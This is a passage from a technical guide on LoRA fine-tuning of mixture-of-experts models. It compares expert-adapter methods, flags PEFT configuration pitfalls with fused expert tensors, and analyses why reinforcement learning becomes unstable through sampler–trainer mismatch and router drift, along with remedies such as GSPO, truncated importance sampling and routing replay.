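On a small dataset of 1,000 examples with 500 tokens each, the attention adapters in each layer of Qwen3-235B train on all 500,000 tokens. The router sends each token to only 8 of the layer's 128 experts, so the average expert's adapter trains on 31,250 tokens. In Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts per token, the average is about 8,900. Uneven routing leaves some experts with far fewer. A Qwen3 expert that receives a tenth of the average trains on 3,125 tokens, or about six examples' worth.

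Each expert sees even fewer tokens in a single update. In a batch of eight examples with 4,000 tokens in total, the average Qwen3 expert gets 250 and the neglected one gets 25. A gradient from 25 tokens is mostly noise. Adam can make this worse because it divides each step by the size of recent gradients, so a weak, noisy gradient can move an adapter about as far as a strong one. Larger batches would help, but Thinking Machines Lab found that they sometimes hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, regardless of rank.

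Expert adapters seem to rarely go without any gradient. When Lee, Yun and colleagues tracked one set of expert adapters on OLMoE over 50 steps, only about 3% of adapter rows had no gradient. But gradient size varied widely between experts, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times the mean.

Adapting the experts also divides a fixed number of parameters among many adapters. The 102 million parameters needed for rank 32 on Qwen3-235B's attention would allow only rank one-half on its experts, below the minimum of 1. Using many low-rank adapters is also slow because it requires many small matrix multiplications.

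### Four ways to spend the budget

In 2026, four research teams proposed ways around these problems. They differ in how they divide up the adapters.

**HELLoRA** puts adapters on attention, the router, and only the experts in each layer that receive the most tokens. To find these experts, it first trains briefly on 10% of the data and counts how many tokens each expert receives. It then usually keeps adapters on as many experts per layer as the router selects for each token. The remaining experts stay frozen, but the router can still select them.

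Wei and colleagues tested the method on OLMoE, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE with ten random seeds. Compared with rank-32 adapters on every expert, it used 16–30% as many trainable parameters and trained OLMoE 1.9 times as fast. On GSM8K, OLMoE improved from 26.4% to 29.5%. The other two models gained about half a point, within the noise, but Mixtral improved by five points on code.

Choosing the most-used experts seems to matter. On OLMoE, adapting eight random experts per layer gave 27.1%, and adapting the eight least-used gave 25.9%. But adapting random experts also beat adapting all 64, so part of the gain came from training fewer parameters. Lower-rank adapters on every expert might have the same effect. The main comparison doesn't test this, because every adapted expert gets rank 32.

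Of the three models, only DeepSeekMoE had shared experts, and Wei and colleagues adapted them in both conditions. They suggest that this left less to gain from choosing which routed experts to adapt. It also changed the best number of routed experts to adapt, which was 12 per layer even though the router picks 6. On maths, those 12 handled only about 52% of the routed selections, and the rest went to experts without an adapter.

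**DR-LoRA** starts every expert at a low rank and adds more where it seems useful. It scores each expert as

$$S = \frac{f \times g}{(r + 1)^{\gamma}}$$

where $f$ is a running average of the expert's gate weight, $g$ measures how strongly its adapter is still learning, $r$ is its current rank, and $\gamma$ is 1.2 by default. Every 200 steps, the highest-scoring experts in each layer receive extra rank. Suppose two experts are learning equally strongly, one with $f = 0.10$ and rank 8, the other with $f = 0.05$ and rank 2. Their scores are in the ratio 0.007 to 0.013, so the less-used expert grows first.

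Deng, Li and colleagues tested three small models on six tasks with three seeds each. At a matched average rank of 32, DR-LoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 2.7–3.1 points on average. Without the denominator, a few experts received most of the rank and the method did worse than ordinary LoRA. Adding rank to random experts barely improved results. DR-LoRA doesn't save memory, because it reserves space for every expert to grow to twice the average rank.

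**ACE** merges expert adapters that produce similar outputs. After 150 steps of ordinary training, it runs the same 10,000 tokens through every expert adapter in a layer, regardless of where the router would send them, and compares the outputs. It then replaces each group of similar adapters with one shared adapter whose rank is the sum of theirs. For example, 23 rank-2 adapters become one rank-46 adapter with the same number of parameters. The shared adapter then learns from the tokens of all 23 experts, and if the router sends a token to several of them, the GPU computes the adapter's output only once.

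This works for the first two matrices in each expert because their input is the same across experts. The third matrix takes a different input in each expert, so ACE leaves its adapters separate. Across eight commonsense benchmarks and three seeds, ACE gained 1.5 points on OLMoE, 0.5 on Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.9 on Moonlight. Training was 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

On OLMoE, sharing an adapter within groups of experts worked better than sharing one across the whole layer. One adapter for all the experts in a layer scored 73.6, below the 74.1 of separate adapters. Random groups scored 74.7 and similarity-based groups 75.6, so random grouping alone achieved about 40% of the gain over separate adapters.

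**MoE²-LoRA** creates one pool of 128 or 256 small adapters for the whole model instead of tying adapters to particular experts. In each layer, a small trainable matrix selects four or six adapters from the pool, based on the frozen router's scores and a compressed copy of the token's vector. The layer adds their weighted output to the output of the original experts. Layers can therefore share adapters, and most adapters end up serving a few neighbouring layers.

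*MoE²-LoRA* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models of the four teams. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, its method averaged 81.6 over four maths and code tests, compared with 80.1 for an adapter on each expert and 81.2 for full fine-tuning. Its gains over an adapter on each expert were larger on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at 4.1 and 3.1 points, but on both models it stayed well below full fine-tuning. The method also beat two other adapter methods on medical images with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

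Each result comes from a single training run, and the parameter budgets were very small. The 39 million trainable parameters on Qwen3-30B-A3B are fewer than the 52 million needed for rank-1 adapters on every expert matrix. The adapters also change from token to token, which prevents merging them into the model's weights and requires inference software that supports the extra routing.

| Method | Models in the main comparison | Gain over an adapter on every expert, in points | Runs per result |
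| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELLoRA | OLMoE, Mixtral 8x7B, DeepSeekMoE | 3.1, 0.6, 0.4 (GSM8K) | 10 |
| DR-LoRA | OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE, LLaMA-MoE | 3.1, 2.7, 2.9 (six tasks) | 3 |
| ACE | OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE, Moonlight | 1.5, 0.5, 1.9 (eight benchmarks) | 3 |
| MoE²-LoRA | OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.1, 3.1, 1.4 (four tests) | 1 |

These gains aren't comparable because the tasks, budgets and baselines differ. Nearly all the results come from the methods' own developers, and none of the papers tests any of the other three methods. The largest model tested has 48 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to a model the size of Qwen3-235B or Kimi K3.

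There is also direct evidence that such rankings depend on the set-up. Deng, Li and colleagues tested two older alternatives to LoRA, AdaLoRA and PERFT-R, on OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, and found that both beat LoRA on both models. When Lee, Yun and colleagues tested the same methods on the same models, LoRA did better than either alternative on both.

Learning rates are one possible reason. For maths on OLMoE, Wei and colleagues trained their LoRA baseline at 4 × 10⁻⁴, while Lee, Yun and colleagues used 10⁻⁵, a rate 40 times lower. Each team used the same rate for its new method as for ordinary LoRA. If the new method simply learns faster at that rate, part of its advantage might disappear with a better-tuned baseline. Sweeping learning rates for ordinary LoRA is a sensible step before adopting any of the four.

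### When "all layers" means attention alone

A run can also leave the experts without adapters by accident. PyTorch normally keeps each weight matrix in an `nn.Linear` object, and LoRA libraries search for these objects to decide where to put adapters. Fast MoE code instead stacks all the experts of a layer into one three-dimensional tensor so that the GPU can process them together. This tensor is a bare `nn.Parameter`, so the search skips it. The loss still falls because the attention adapters are learning.

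The error has become easier to make. According to Axolotl's *MoE Expert Quantization*, version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library switched expert layers from `nn.Linear` to fused tensors. Settings that covered the experts under version 4 may therefore cover only attention under version 5. Tools that compress linear layers to 4 bits miss the experts too, so unexpectedly high memory use is a warning sign. Axolotl added a separate option for compressing experts, which reduced one model's memory use from about 127 to 23 GiB.

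The setting `all-linear` doesn't apply LoRA to fused experts, although Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, says it applies LoRA to all weight matrices. That description is correct for the dense models in the guide's examples. Leaving the setting out doesn't help, because the library then uses default targets for common models, typically attention matrices such as `q_proj` and `v_proj` (Hugging Face, *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*).

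On the day OpenAI released gpt-oss, the developer hiyouga (2025), in *[model] add gpt oss* published a three-step LoRA recipe for the popular tool LLaMA-Factory. hiyouga agreed with a commenter, BenjaminBossan, who pointed out the next day that the recipe seemed to adapt only the linear layers, while about 90% of the smaller gpt-oss model's parameters are in the MoE layers.

In PEFT, the remedy is to name the fused tensors under a separate option, `target_parameters`. This configuration for Qwen3-235B follows the divide-by-eight rule, and the loop below it counts what will actually train:

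```python
config = LoraConfig(
    r=32, lora_alpha=32, lora_dropout=0.0,
    target_modules=["q_proj", "k_proj", "v_proj", "o_proj"],
    target_parameters=["mlp.experts.gate_up_proj",
                       "mlp.experts.down_proj"],
    rank_pattern={"experts.gate_up_proj": 4,
                  "experts.down_proj": 4},
)
model = get_peft_model(model, config)

counts = {"experts": 0, "attention": 0, "other": 0}
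for name, p in model.named_parameters():
    if p.requires_grad:
        part = ("experts" if ".experts." in name
                else "attention" if "attn" in name
                else "other")
        counts[part] += p.numel()
print(counts)
```

Dropout is zero because PEFT requires this for adapters on fused tensors, as FriendliAI's *qwen3 30b a3b peft18 moe lora demo* notes. The loop should run before the model is sharded, since a sharded parameter can appear to have a size of zero.

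The attention count should be about 102 million and the expert count about 616 million. The expert count is lower than the 813 million calculated earlier because the fused layout joins two of each expert's three matrices, which then share one of their adapter matrices. If the expert count is zero, the run would train only attention. PEFT's `print_trainable_parameters()` gives only the total, which would be about 0.3% of the model with the experts and 0.04% without them.

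A second useful check is to look at $B$ after a few training steps. $B$ starts at zero, so any expert that has received tokens should now have nonzero values in its part of $B$. If all the expert values are still zero, the adapters exist but aren't learning.

Counting the adapters is safer than inferring their placement from the settings or the names in the model files. VeOmni, another training library, automatically redirects the usual names for feed-forward matrices to the fused experts, according to its manual, *LoRA Fine-Tuning*. The same list of names can therefore cover the experts in one tool and miss them in another. The downloaded Qwen3 files list every expert separately, and VeOmni fuses them only when it loads the model.

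Using `all-linear` can confound comparisons between dense and sparse models, because the dense model gets adapters on its feed-forward layers and the sparse one may not. If the sparse model then learns less of a trained behaviour, the cause could be the missing adapters rather than sparsity. A paper that reports "LoRA on all layers" for a sparse model should also report the number of trainable parameters, so that readers can check whether the feed-forward layers had adapters.

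Adapting the experts properly adds overhead beyond the extra parameters. Unsloth explains that the usual implementation computes the full-size update $BA$ for every expert in a layer, even those no token uses. For one layer of Qwen3-235B, these updates take 4.8 GB at 16 bits. Unsloth's code avoids this by reordering the multiplications. Hugging Face warns that the overhead is worst when the model generates text, and recommends merging the adapters into the weights before generation.

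### A default

For most supervised fine-tuning, a good default is to adapt attention and all the routed experts, giving each routed expert the whole LoRA rank divided by the number of active experts. Shared experts should get the undivided rank, since every token uses them. The router can stay frozen. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and nearly the same at every rank, so one sweep around that value is usually enough.

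**If memory is limited or the software can't adapt experts,** attention-only training is an acceptable fallback, and on Qwen1.5-MoE it lost almost no performance. But a negative result from attention-only training is weak evidence, because training the experts on the same data might have had more effect.

**If the model has very many experts,** adapting only the ones that receive the most tokens becomes more attractive. Even rank-1 adapters on every routed expert in Kimi K3 total 1.6 billion parameters. Of the four new methods, HELLoRA is the simplest to try, since it requires only a count of tokens per expert and its adapters merge normally. However, current PEFT adapts a fused tensor as a whole, so selecting experts within it takes custom code. A control run with the same number of randomly chosen experts is worth including.

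On a large dataset, an adapter with a low rank can run out of capacity and learn more slowly than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank is the first thing to try. In reinforcement learning, a low rank is enough because each scored rollout carries very little information. Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning with rank 1 in reinforcement learning on dense models.

In a comparison of a sparse model with a dense one, the adapters should cover the same kinds of layer in both. Training each model again with adapters only on the attention layers is a useful control that takes little extra compute. It shows how much of any difference between the models depends on training the experts.

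## Why reinforcement learning becomes unstable on sparse models

Reinforcement learning on a sparse model can go well for many steps and then collapse, with the reward dropping sharply and not recovering. Using a recipe that works on dense models does little to prevent this. *What Broke & Why* describes a run that moved a working recipe to an MoE model without changing the data or the reward, and failed by step 10.

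The trouble starts with the small numerical differences between sampler and trainer, which can change the choice of experts.

### From a rounding error to a different expert

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. In BF16, which can't represent 257, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPU programs order sums for speed, and that the order can depend on how many requests the sampler is handling. The sampler may therefore compute different numbers for the same text. Some runs widen the gap between sampler and trainer by generating text in 8 bits and training in 16.

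In a dense model, rounding errors mostly stay small. In a sparse one, they can decide which of two nearly tied experts runs.

Take the four-expert layer from the start of the report, where the router picks two experts for each token. Expert 3 has a score of 2.0 and outputs (2, 0), and expert 1 outputs (1, 4). Suppose expert 4 outputs (−1, 2) and almost ties with expert 1:

| Program | Expert 1's score | Expert 4's score | Experts that run | Layer output |
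| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampler | 1.000 | 0.999 | 3 and 1 | (1.73, 1.08) |
| Trainer | 0.999 | 1.000 | 3 and 4 | (1.19, 0.54) |

If expert 4's score were far below expert 1's, lowering expert 1's score by 0.001 would change the output by less than 0.001. The swap changes it by 0.76, over 900 times as much.

A single swap matters less in a real model. Qwen3-30B-A3B adds up the outputs of eight experts per layer, and the expert at the cutoff has the smallest gate weight of the eight. But the model has 48 layers, and a response has thousands of tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning software, notes that swaps can occur independently at every layer and every token.

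The altered output goes into the next layer, where it can change which experts the router chooses. It also affects later tokens, because attention reads stored results from every earlier token (the key–value cache). *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that those results depend on which experts ran when they were computed.

### Two factors in the importance ratio

If the sampler and trainer give a token different probabilities, the token appears in the rollouts more or less often than the trainer's copy of the model would produce it. The standard correction multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, the token's contribution is multiplied by 1.5.

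Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, split this ratio into two factors. Write $\mu$ for probabilities from the sampler and $\pi$ for probabilities from the trainer. The subscript "old" marks the weights that generated the response, $\theta$ marks the current weights, and $e$ is the set of experts that processed the token $y_t$. Leaving out the preceding text, which is the same throughout, the ratio is

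$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e^{\pi})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e^{\pi})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{policy staleness}}$$

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.20, and the trainer gives it 0.25 with the same weights and 0.30 after some updates. The mismatch is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, the staleness is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, and their product is 1.5.

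Both factors depend on the choice of experts. In the mismatch factor, the weights are identical, but rounding can make $e^{\pi}_{\text{old}}$ differ from $e^{\mu}_{\text{old}}$. In the staleness factor, both probabilities come from the trainer, but updates have changed the weights, so $e^{\pi}$ can differ from $e^{\pi}_{\text{old}}$.

Staleness arises because generating rollouts is slow, and trainers usually make several updates from each batch. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a setting that splits 2,048 rollouts into groups of 128. When the trainer reaches the last group, it has updated the model 15 times since the sampler generated those responses. Asynchronous runs, where the sampler and trainer work at the same time, add more delay.

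With only one update per batch, the staleness factor is exactly 1 and only mismatch remains. GRPO, the widely used algorithm that compares each rollout with others for the same prompt, originally used only the staleness factor, so in this case its ratio is 1 for every token, however large the mismatch between sampler and trainer. Mismatch alone can make training collapse. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested one update per batch with an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer, and training was stable with the mismatch factor included but collapsed quickly without it.

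### Is the ratio invalid when experts change?

*What Broke & Why* calls the ratio invalid for every token whose experts changed. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a computer terminal, similarly says that in a model with 95.5% of its parameters in experts, the ratio compares two different networks rather than two versions of the same network.

Importance sampling needs only a token's two probabilities, and it gives the right answer on average whichever experts produced them. But when the experts change between the two calculations, some of the ratios between those probabilities become very large or very small, which makes the gradient noisy.

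How far a ratio moves also depends on how confident the model is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the mismatch ratio as

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1 - p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token, $q$ is the sampler's, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their log-odds. Suppose the odds are twice as high in the trainer, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$. If $p$ is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.01. If $p$ is 0.2, it is 1.8. The same disagreement hardly matters for a token the model is sure of and matters a lot for one it isn't.

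A probability ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the sampler and trainer used the same experts. Jin and colleagues give an example in which two experts produce the same output for a token. Swapping them leaves every probability unchanged, but the gradient goes to a different expert's weights. Ma and colleagues regard gradients to experts that the sampler didn't use as noise, whereas Jin and colleagues argue that the trainer's choice of experts is the right one because those experts belong to the model being trained. The mathematics supports Jin and colleagues, though a biased gradient can still be useful if it is much less noisy.

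### Why correcting token by token is an approximation

The reward is for the whole response, so the exact correction is the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of all its token ratios. Most algorithms instead correct each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues show when this works. Write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. Then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

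The right-hand side is a first-order approximation because it drops every term that multiplies two or more $\delta$s. Its gradient is the gradient of the token-level objective. If all the $\delta$s are tiny, improving the token-level objective therefore also improves the expected reward.

The approximation gets worse as the ratios move away from 1. For a response of 1,000 tokens with the same $\delta$ at every token:

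| $\delta$ at each token | Exact product | First-order approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |

Real $\delta$s are positive and negative and partly cancel, so the table exaggerates the effect of many small errors. Large errors on a few tokens are less likely to cancel. If two tokens have a ratio of 5 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the exact product is 25 and the approximation gives 9. The exact gradient would multiply every token's contribution by 25, while the token-level gradient multiplies two of them by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

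Trainers accept this error because the exact product usually varies so widely over thousands of tokens that a few responses would dominate each update.

Longer responses make the problem worse. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proves that when training ignores the mismatch, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the response length. Tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

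### How often the sampler and trainer disagree

Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch directly. They used SGLang, a common sampler, to generate Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, about 20 million tokens in total. They then ran the same text through Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, with the same weights, and compared the two sets of token probabilities. They used Qwen3-8B as a dense baseline.

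Their main measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. They estimated it as the average of $r - 1 - \ln r$ over all tokens, where $r$ is the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. The estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the sparse model and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the dense one. If every token were off by the same proportion, these figures would mean errors of about 5.5% and 3.6%. The two models differed more at the extremes than on average, and tokens whose probabilities differed more than twofold were about ten times as common in the sparse model.

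They also found that about 10% of router decisions differed in at least one expert, and that 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If each of the 48 layers had an independent 10% chance of differing, 99.4% of tokens would be affected (1 − 0.9⁴⁸). About 6% of tokens matched in every layer, about ten times as many as independence predicts, so the differences cluster in certain tokens. Some layers being less reliable than others can't explain this, because unequal rates with the same average would push the expected figure above 99.4%. A more likely reason is that a different expert in one layer changes the input to every later layer, which makes further differences more likely.

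Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller model with different software. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the sampler and trainer differed in 3.7 of 24 layers on average. They matched in every layer for 8.0% of tokens, compared with about 1.8% if errors were independent across layers. Yu and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of the 256 likeliest next tokens at each of 6,000 positions. The sampler's and trainer's values differed by more than 0.5, a factor of about 1.6 in probability, for 9.87% of these tokens in the sparse model and 0.003% in a dense model from the same family.

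Routing accounts for much of this. In Yu and colleagues' data, the share of large gaps rose from 4.5% at positions where all the experts matched to 18.5% where the experts differed in seven or more layers. But even 4.5% is far above the dense figure. Earlier tokens are a plausible cause, since their experts may have differed even where the current token's did not. Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they forced the trainer to use the sampler's experts for the whole text, KL fell to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, which closed almost nine-tenths of the gap with the dense model.

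Sparse models also vary a great deal among themselves. Ma and colleagues' later measurements include a slightly lower figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Model | KL between sampler and trainer | Tokens differing more than twofold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 440 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 3,900 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, fine-tuned | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 10,000 |
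| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 58,000 |

Moonlight's KL is lower than that of the dense Qwen3-8B. Moonlight has the same number and size of experts as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so neither explains the elevenfold difference in their KL. The two models also differ in router function and training, but the measurements don't show which of these is responsible. Anyone planning a run should measure the KL of their own model.

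### Router drift

Router drift is the change in which experts a token goes to as training updates the weights. It affects the staleness factor, and better agreement between the two programs does nothing to stop it. (Jin and colleagues also use the term for differences between the sampler and trainer.)

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, an earlier Qwen paper by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), found that after each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response had changed. Ma and colleagues also reported 10%, but they counted routers with any difference between sampler and trainer, not individual experts. If most of those routers swapped one expert out of eight, only a little over 1% of individual choices differed. One update would then change the routing several times as much as switching between sampler and trainer does.

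Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, followed drift through a run that collapsed. For each token, they took the experts that the old router had chosen and measured how much the log of each one's router probability had changed. They averaged the absolute changes over experts and layers to get $\Delta$, then defined the router-shift ratio as

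$$\gamma = e^{-\Delta}$$

A value of 1 means no change, and 0.98 means that the probabilities moved by about 2% on average.

During GRPO training of Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, $\gamma$ fell and the share of tokens with $\gamma$ below 0.8 rose. Importance ratios became more volatile, clipping came in bursts, and the reward then collapsed. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its ratio has moved too far in the direction the update is pushing it, typically below 0.8 or above 1.2.

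The abstract says that volatile ratios and bursts of clipping "consistently precede training collapse", and attributes them to changes in routing. The analysis reports only that routing drift coincides with them. The measured drift was also small, with the average $\gamma$ staying above 0.98 and no more than about 1% of tokens falling below 0.8. A few badly affected tokens could still do harm, but noisy updates would also make the routing drift, so the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Stronger evidence comes from a small test model, where giving less weight to tokens with high drift made training more stable.

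Freezing the router doesn't solve the problem. When Ma and colleagues froze it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the run still collapsed. As in supervised fine-tuning, a frozen router can still change which experts it selects.

Dense models can also collapse, even though they have no router. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. In the 4B run, the mismatch surged at about the same time as accuracy fell, and a learning rate ten times lower kept the mismatch down. The mismatch therefore depends on the weights as well as the software. They hypothesize that noisy updates move the model to weights where rounding errors have larger effects, which would make the next updates noisier still. Sparse models usually start with a larger mismatch, and expert swaps can increase it further.

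### Warning signs

Collapse is worth catching early because it may be irreversible. Zheng, Liu and colleagues report that they often could not recover a collapsed run, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuning the settings.

Before training, the mismatch between sampler and trainer should be measured by having the sampler generate some responses and the trainer score them with the same weights. The difference between their token probabilities gives a baseline. Yu and colleagues' detailed comparison took about eight minutes on four A100 GPUs. During training, the sampler should save each token's probability as it generates the token, and the trainer should compute its own probabilities before the first update on the batch. Otherwise the comparison mixes the mismatch with staleness, which is the difference caused by weight updates.

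The KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer is the most direct signal of instability. It should stay close to its baseline, and a steady rise is a bad sign even while the reward is still improving. A fixed threshold is less useful because the baseline varies widely among healthy models.

The share of tokens whose probabilities differ more than twofold is easier to interpret, and it shows extreme cases that an average can hide. This share passed 10% after step 60 in one of Ma and colleagues' collapsing runs, but stayed below 0.01% in the runs where the trainer used the sampler's experts.

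The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, should generally shrink as the model learns the training problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw it grow, which they attribute to noise. In an asynchronous run without corrections, Jin and colleagues saw the norm and the KL divergence rise sharply together as the reward fell. A growing norm is most worrying when the reward has stopped improving.

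Entropy here means how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which is different from the routing entropy used in supervised fine-tuning. It fell almost to zero in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' collapsing run, leaving the model with little variety to learn from. It fluctuated heavily in Ma and colleagues' unstable runs and rose steadily after about step 25 in their stable run. A sudden change in either direction deserves attention, but a slow rise may be healthy.

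Response length can give an earlier but less reliable warning. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' 4B run, it jumped from about 1,000 tokens to over 3,000 around step 100, about 200 steps before the collapse. But length also rose rapidly early in Ma and colleagues' stable run, so a jump is mainly a reason to check the other signals. In Jin and colleagues' run, length fell from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 during the collapse itself.

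Logging the two factors of the importance ratio separately helps to find the cause of instability. If the mismatch is high before the first update, the fault lies in the software or the number formats. In agent training, the text is also worth checking. *T1* describes a system that stores each message as text and rebuilds the whole history before every turn, which can change how the history splits into tokens. If the mismatch stays low while the staleness ratios become volatile and clipping increases, the trainer is probably making too many updates from each batch, or updates that are too large.

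## Ways to stabilise reinforcement learning and how to choose

Most stabilising methods mainly address one factor of the importance ratio, either mismatch or staleness, so the choice of method depends largely on how many updates a run makes from each batch of rollouts.

| Method | What it does | Reduces harm from mismatch | Reduces harm from staleness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSPO | Clips whole responses by their average token ratio | No | Yes |
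| TIS | Caps each token's ratio | Yes | Only if applied to the full ratio |
| IcePop | Drops tokens on which sampler and trainer disagree strongly | Yes | No |
| R2 | Reuses the experts the trainer chose before its first update | No | Routing only |
| R3 | Reuses the experts the sampler chose | Routing only | Routing only |
| Router-shift weighting | Gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed | No | Routing only |
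| PR² | Replays a forecast of the router's next choices | No | Routing only |
| Precision fixes | Reduce rounding differences | Yes | No |

### One ratio for the whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), introduced by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, replaces GRPO's separate token ratios with a single ratio for each response. If $w_t$ is the staleness factor for token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, GSPO uses their geometric mean:

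$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln w_t\right)$$

Averaging brings $s$ very close to 1, so the clipping range has to be narrow. Zheng, Liu and colleagues let $s$ fall to 0.0003 below 1 or rise to 0.0004 above it, whereas GRPO typically lets a token's ratio move 0.2 from 1.

Suppose a better-than-average response has 1,000 tokens, two with a ratio of 5 and the rest with a ratio of 1. GRPO excludes the two outliers and trains on the other 998 tokens. GSPO's ratio, $s$, is 1.0032, which is out of range, so GSPO excludes the whole response. If the response had 10,000 tokens and the same two outliers, $s$ would be 1.0003 and GSPO would keep every token. The exact ratio for the whole response is 25 in both cases, so GSPO works more as a rule for discarding responses than as an exact correction.

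An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with GSPO's clipping, the learning curves with and without multiplying by the ratio mostly overlapped.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that GSPO converged normally without routing replay on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, while GRPO needed it. But GSPO compares only the trainer's own probabilities, so with one update per batch, $s$ is always 1 and it can't correct any mismatch.

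### Capping or dropping extreme ratios

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's contribution by its mismatch ratio, up to a cap $C$:

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)},\; C\right)$$

With a cap of $C = 2$, a token with a ratio of 1.5 gets a weight of 1.5, and a token with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 2. The cap introduces some bias, but it stops a few extreme tokens from dominating an update. The method adds almost no computation, because the sampler already calculates the probability of every token it generates.

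IcePop goes further and drops tokens with large discrepancies. This protects the update from ratios that reflect rounding more than the model, but the model learns nothing from those tokens. Neither method accounts for which experts ran.

### Replaying the experts

Routing replay holds the choice of experts fixed during training. In the R2 version, the trainer records its own choices when it first processes a batch, then reuses them for every update on that batch. This removes changes in routing from the staleness factor. R2 has no effect when there is only one update per batch, because the trainer's choices haven't changed yet.

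Rollout routing replay (R3), proposed by Ma and colleagues, uses the sampler's choices instead. The sampler returns the chosen experts along with each token, and the trainer uses them both when it computes the old probabilities and when it updates the model. If $T_{\mu}$ is the set of experts the sampler used and $s_i$ is the trainer's current score for expert $i$, the gate weights are

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T_{\mu}} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in T_{\mu}$$

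R3 takes only the choice of experts from the sampler. The trainer still computes the scores, so the router keeps learning how much weight to give each chosen expert. In the four-expert example, R3 makes the trainer use experts 3 and 1, as the sampler did, so the trainer's output is within 0.001 of the sampler's instead of 0.76 away.

Ma and colleagues found that R3 roughly halved the KL divergence between the sampler and trainer on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral and Moonlight, and cut it by 71% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Tokens whose probabilities differed more than twofold became 10 to 90 times rarer. Some mismatch remains because the token vectors, router scores and expert weights can still differ between the sampler and trainer, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out.

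When a response is generated in stages, as in agent tasks, the sampler keeps its key–value cache from earlier turns, so R3 requires it to keep the recorded experts with that cache. *Miles v0.1* describes software that does this for whole multi-turn episodes.

A harder case arises when the sampler pauses a long response, receives new weights and then continues. It usually reprocesses the first part with the new weights, which can change that part's experts. The tokens in the first part then need the old routes, while the later tokens depend on the new ones, so no single set of routes is right for both. Ma and colleagues describe three consistent solutions:

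- The trainer can process the two parts as separate sequences, at the cost of extra computation.
- The sampler can replay the old routes when it reprocesses the first part, which requires changes to its code.
- The sampler can continue from the old cache, but the new tokens then rely on out-of-date results.

### How much R3 helped

Ma and colleagues tested R3 mainly on versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using up to 180 batches (which they call steps) of 2,048 rollouts each. The table gives the best average over four maths benchmarks.

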